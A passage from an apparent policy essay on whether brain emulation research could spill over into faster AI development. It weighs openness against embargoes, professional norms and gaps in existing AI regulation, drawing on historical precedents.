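They thought emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because computers would be slower and its effects more gradual. In a separate forecasting model, Sandberg assumed that an emulation needs enough computing power, a project that can afford it, a good enough scanner and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. If the neuroscience comes last, computing may be very cheap by then. If running an emulation cost $40,000 an hour today and the cost halved every two years, it would cost $1,250 an hour in ten years and about $39 in twenty. Few people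 would copy an emulated worker at $40,000 an hour, but at $39 they might make millions of copies almost at once.

Eckersley and Sandberg also suggested that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would then be more emulations at the start. If laboratories had already stored scans of a thousand people when neuroscientists learned the last thing needed to run them, a thousand different minds could start running, and copies of one person would be less likely to dominate. They considered this prediction weaker and more dependent on circumstances.

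Eckersley and Sandberg's view of openness depends on computer security. An emulation needs processor time to live and work, so someone who can steal processor time from others can use it to run emulations. If owners can protect their computers, emulation looks comparatively safe, and publishing the technology should make it safer still. If attackers usually win, the arrival of emulations could destabilise relations between countries, and openness could make things worse. They saw some reason to think that computers can be secured, so they tentatively favoured open science and free software.

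Several good arguments about finished emulations apply poorly to spillover. Security that can stop a thief from copying an emulated person cannot stop an AI company from reading a learning rule in a public code library. Slow computers would give less protection against spillover, because a company could run the rule in a network much smaller than a brain. A push to finish emulation sooner would also bring the partial results sooner.

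The case for scanning first is stronger. If Byrnes is right that maps reveal little about how the cortex learns, a project that made its maps first would gain its most dangerous knowledge late, when it was closer to finishing. But if the maps were public, anyone else who found the missing rules could use the maps too.

Secrecy would also be dangerous if the closed project succeeded, because a small group would control the first emulations, and outsiders could not check that the emulations were faithful copies or that the group was using them responsibly. Openness would remedy that. But most projects will probably never get that far, and what matters for them is their partial results. It therefore makes sense to restrict dangerous partial results early on and to let outsiders in before anyone runs a human emulation.

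### Holding back only some results

Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* describes the immediate choice as whether to speed up or slow down fields such as neuroscience and imaging. Funders and laboratories can choose more finely, by publishing some results and delaying others.

People worried about conscious machines, rather than spillover, have proposed similar measures. *We probably shouldn't solve consciousness* calls for regulating neuroscience to prevent anyone from creating such machines. *Against making up our conscious minds* suggests a scale of risk for research and publications, partly modelled on the lists of DNA sequences that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. A scale for spillover might put microscope designs at the bottom, repeated scans of animals that had learned a task somewhere in the middle, and a tested rule for cortical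 learning at the top.

Delay has diminishing returns. Suppose other researchers have a constant chance λ each year of finding the same rule. Withholding it for D years then delays AI developers by an average of

(1 − e^(−λD)) / λ years.

If λ is 0.2, a two-year embargo gains about 1.6 years and a ten-year embargo 4.3, while permanent secrecy gains only five. A short embargo that researchers would accept could therefore gain about a third as much time as permanent secrecy. If several groups were close behind and λ were 1, even permanent secrecy would gain only a year.

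OpenAI tried a delay of this kind in 2019, when it announced the language model GPT-2 but held back the largest version for fear of misuse. The method was public, so others only had to repeat the training. Two graduate students announced their own version six months later, and OpenAI released the one it had held back in November.

Restricted release, in which only approved people see the details, is hard to arrange. In 2011 two teams made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked them to publish without the details that would let others repeat the work. Officials looked for a way to send those details to scientists who needed them, but did not find a workable one in time. The board changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, and journals published both within months.

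Many laboratories already share human genetic data only with approved applicants, and emulation researchers could use the same system for brain maps. It would work badly for a learning rule, because an approved reader could pass the rule on in a sentence.

Funders have the most influence, because they set conditions before there is anything to leak. Their current conditions mostly favour release, as the NIH's and Astera's do. A funder worried about spillover could instead require a review before anyone publishes a rule for how cortical synapses learn. The funder would have to compensate the researchers, since a young scientist who cannot publish an important discovery may not get another job.

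Such conditions could cover most of the people who work directly on emulation, because these researchers are few and depend on a handful of funders. The conditions would not cover the far larger number of neuroscientists who have other reasons to study how synapses change.

### Can norms hold back basic research?

Benson-Tilsen thinks people could delay dangerous AI considerably, though not indefinitely, by combining an international treaty with professional and academic norms and social stigma. He accepts that nobody can stop researchers from thinking, but argues that society could make them afraid to share certain ideas and guilty about working on them. When Byrnes pointed out that Benson-Tilsen had co-written a theoretical paper on how an ideal reasoner could assign probabilities to mathematical statements, Benson-Tilsen replied that, in hindsight, it probably should not have been published.

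Byrnes considers it extraordinarily unlikely that governments could hold AI back indefinitely. They would have to shut down related basic research everywhere, and he doubts that they could regulate people who experiment with small models and post the results online. He points out that research which might lead to cheap uranium enrichment or home-made plagues is still legal, and that nobody is responsible for checking it. He adds that when the United States tried to control the export of an algorithm, the controls failed in practice and a court found them unconstitutional.

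Byrnes slightly overstates his examples. American law automatically classifies information about making nuclear material, whoever produces it, and in 2001 the government used that power to classify a privately developed method of enriching uranium with lasers. The algorithm case concerned encryption software by Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student. A federal judge and later an appeals panel ruled for Bernstein on free-speech grounds, but the appeals court withdrew the panel's ruling to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in 2000, before the rehearing. Governments can therefore restrict private research when they see it as a weapon. The encryption case still supports Byrnes's practical point, because the software had spread around the world in the meantime.

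Professional norms have sometimes limited the spread of research without a law. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear chain reactions, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused. By 1940, when the main idea was already public, American physicists had agreed to hold back sensitive papers, including a measurement showing that pure graphite could work in a reactor. Without that result, German physicists wrongly concluded from tests of their own graphite that it would not work, and they relied on heavy water, which was scarce.

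In December 2024, 38 scientists urged that nobody create "mirror" bacteria. The molecules of such bacteria would be mirror images of those in ordinary life, and the bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Some of the 38 had been working towards creating such organisms. This precedent is encouraging for Benson-Tilsen, but mirror bacteria had few commercial backers, whereas Flourish has plenty of money to look for the brain's algorithms.

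Byrnes also warns that people doing dangerous work may sincerely believe it makes AI safer. He compares them to environmentalists who oppose nuclear power and so harm the environment they want to protect. Researchers looking for an alternative to language models could present themselves as allies of a campaign to pause language models. A norm against "dangerous AI research" would do little to restrain them, because they would not think it applied to their work.

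Byrnes has the better case about basic research in general. A norm that covers only a few specific results, such as a tested rule for cortical learning, is more likely to hold, because researchers can tell when they have found such a result. It would probably last until a company with a strong commercial reason to ignore it made the same discovery.

### A pause on AI that exempts brain research

A government that paused AI development would probably exempt brain research, because people want treatments for brain diseases. Some supporters of emulation would fund it more heavily during a pause. Benson-Tilsen objects that emulation research would then become covert research on AI algorithms. Engineers who could no longer train large models might move into it, and investors might follow them.

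A limit on computing power would not close this gap. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Running Blue Brain's block of rat cortex for a year at natural speed would take

3.1 × 10^12 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 10^20 operations,

a millionth of that limit. A model of the whole mouse cortex would need about 6.6 × 10^22, or one part in 1,500. Training either one might take a hundred times as much and still fall below the threshold.

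Other existing rules leave the same gap. The European Union's AI Act exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research. American policies on dangerous biological research concern pathogens and toxins. Chile, Colorado and California have laws on brain data, but these protect the privacy of the person the data came from. In 2018 the US Commerce Department listed "brain modelling", as an example of work with neural networks, among technologies whose export it might restrict. No general control on brain models followed, and American export rules do not normally cover published research.

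Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published frameworks for testing their most capable models for dangerous abilities. Such testing could detect a dangerous system built on a cortical learning rule, but only once the system existed, and the frameworks do not restrict the use of ideas from neuroscience. As of December 2026, no major emulation group appears to have published a policy on withholding results that might speed up AI.

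Lawmakers could write a narrower exemption that allows researchers to fit brain models to recordings of real neurons but requires a licence to train them on useful tasks. The licence requirement would cover a company that enlarged a model of a mouse cortex and taught it to write software. It would also cover some good neuroscience, since Lappalainen and colleagues learned about the fly's visual system by training a model of it to detect motion. Exempting small models would solve that problem, but it would also let anyone test a new learning rule without a licence. A laboratory could do so in a week or two on a few graphics processors, and the work would look like ordinary neuroscience to an inspector.
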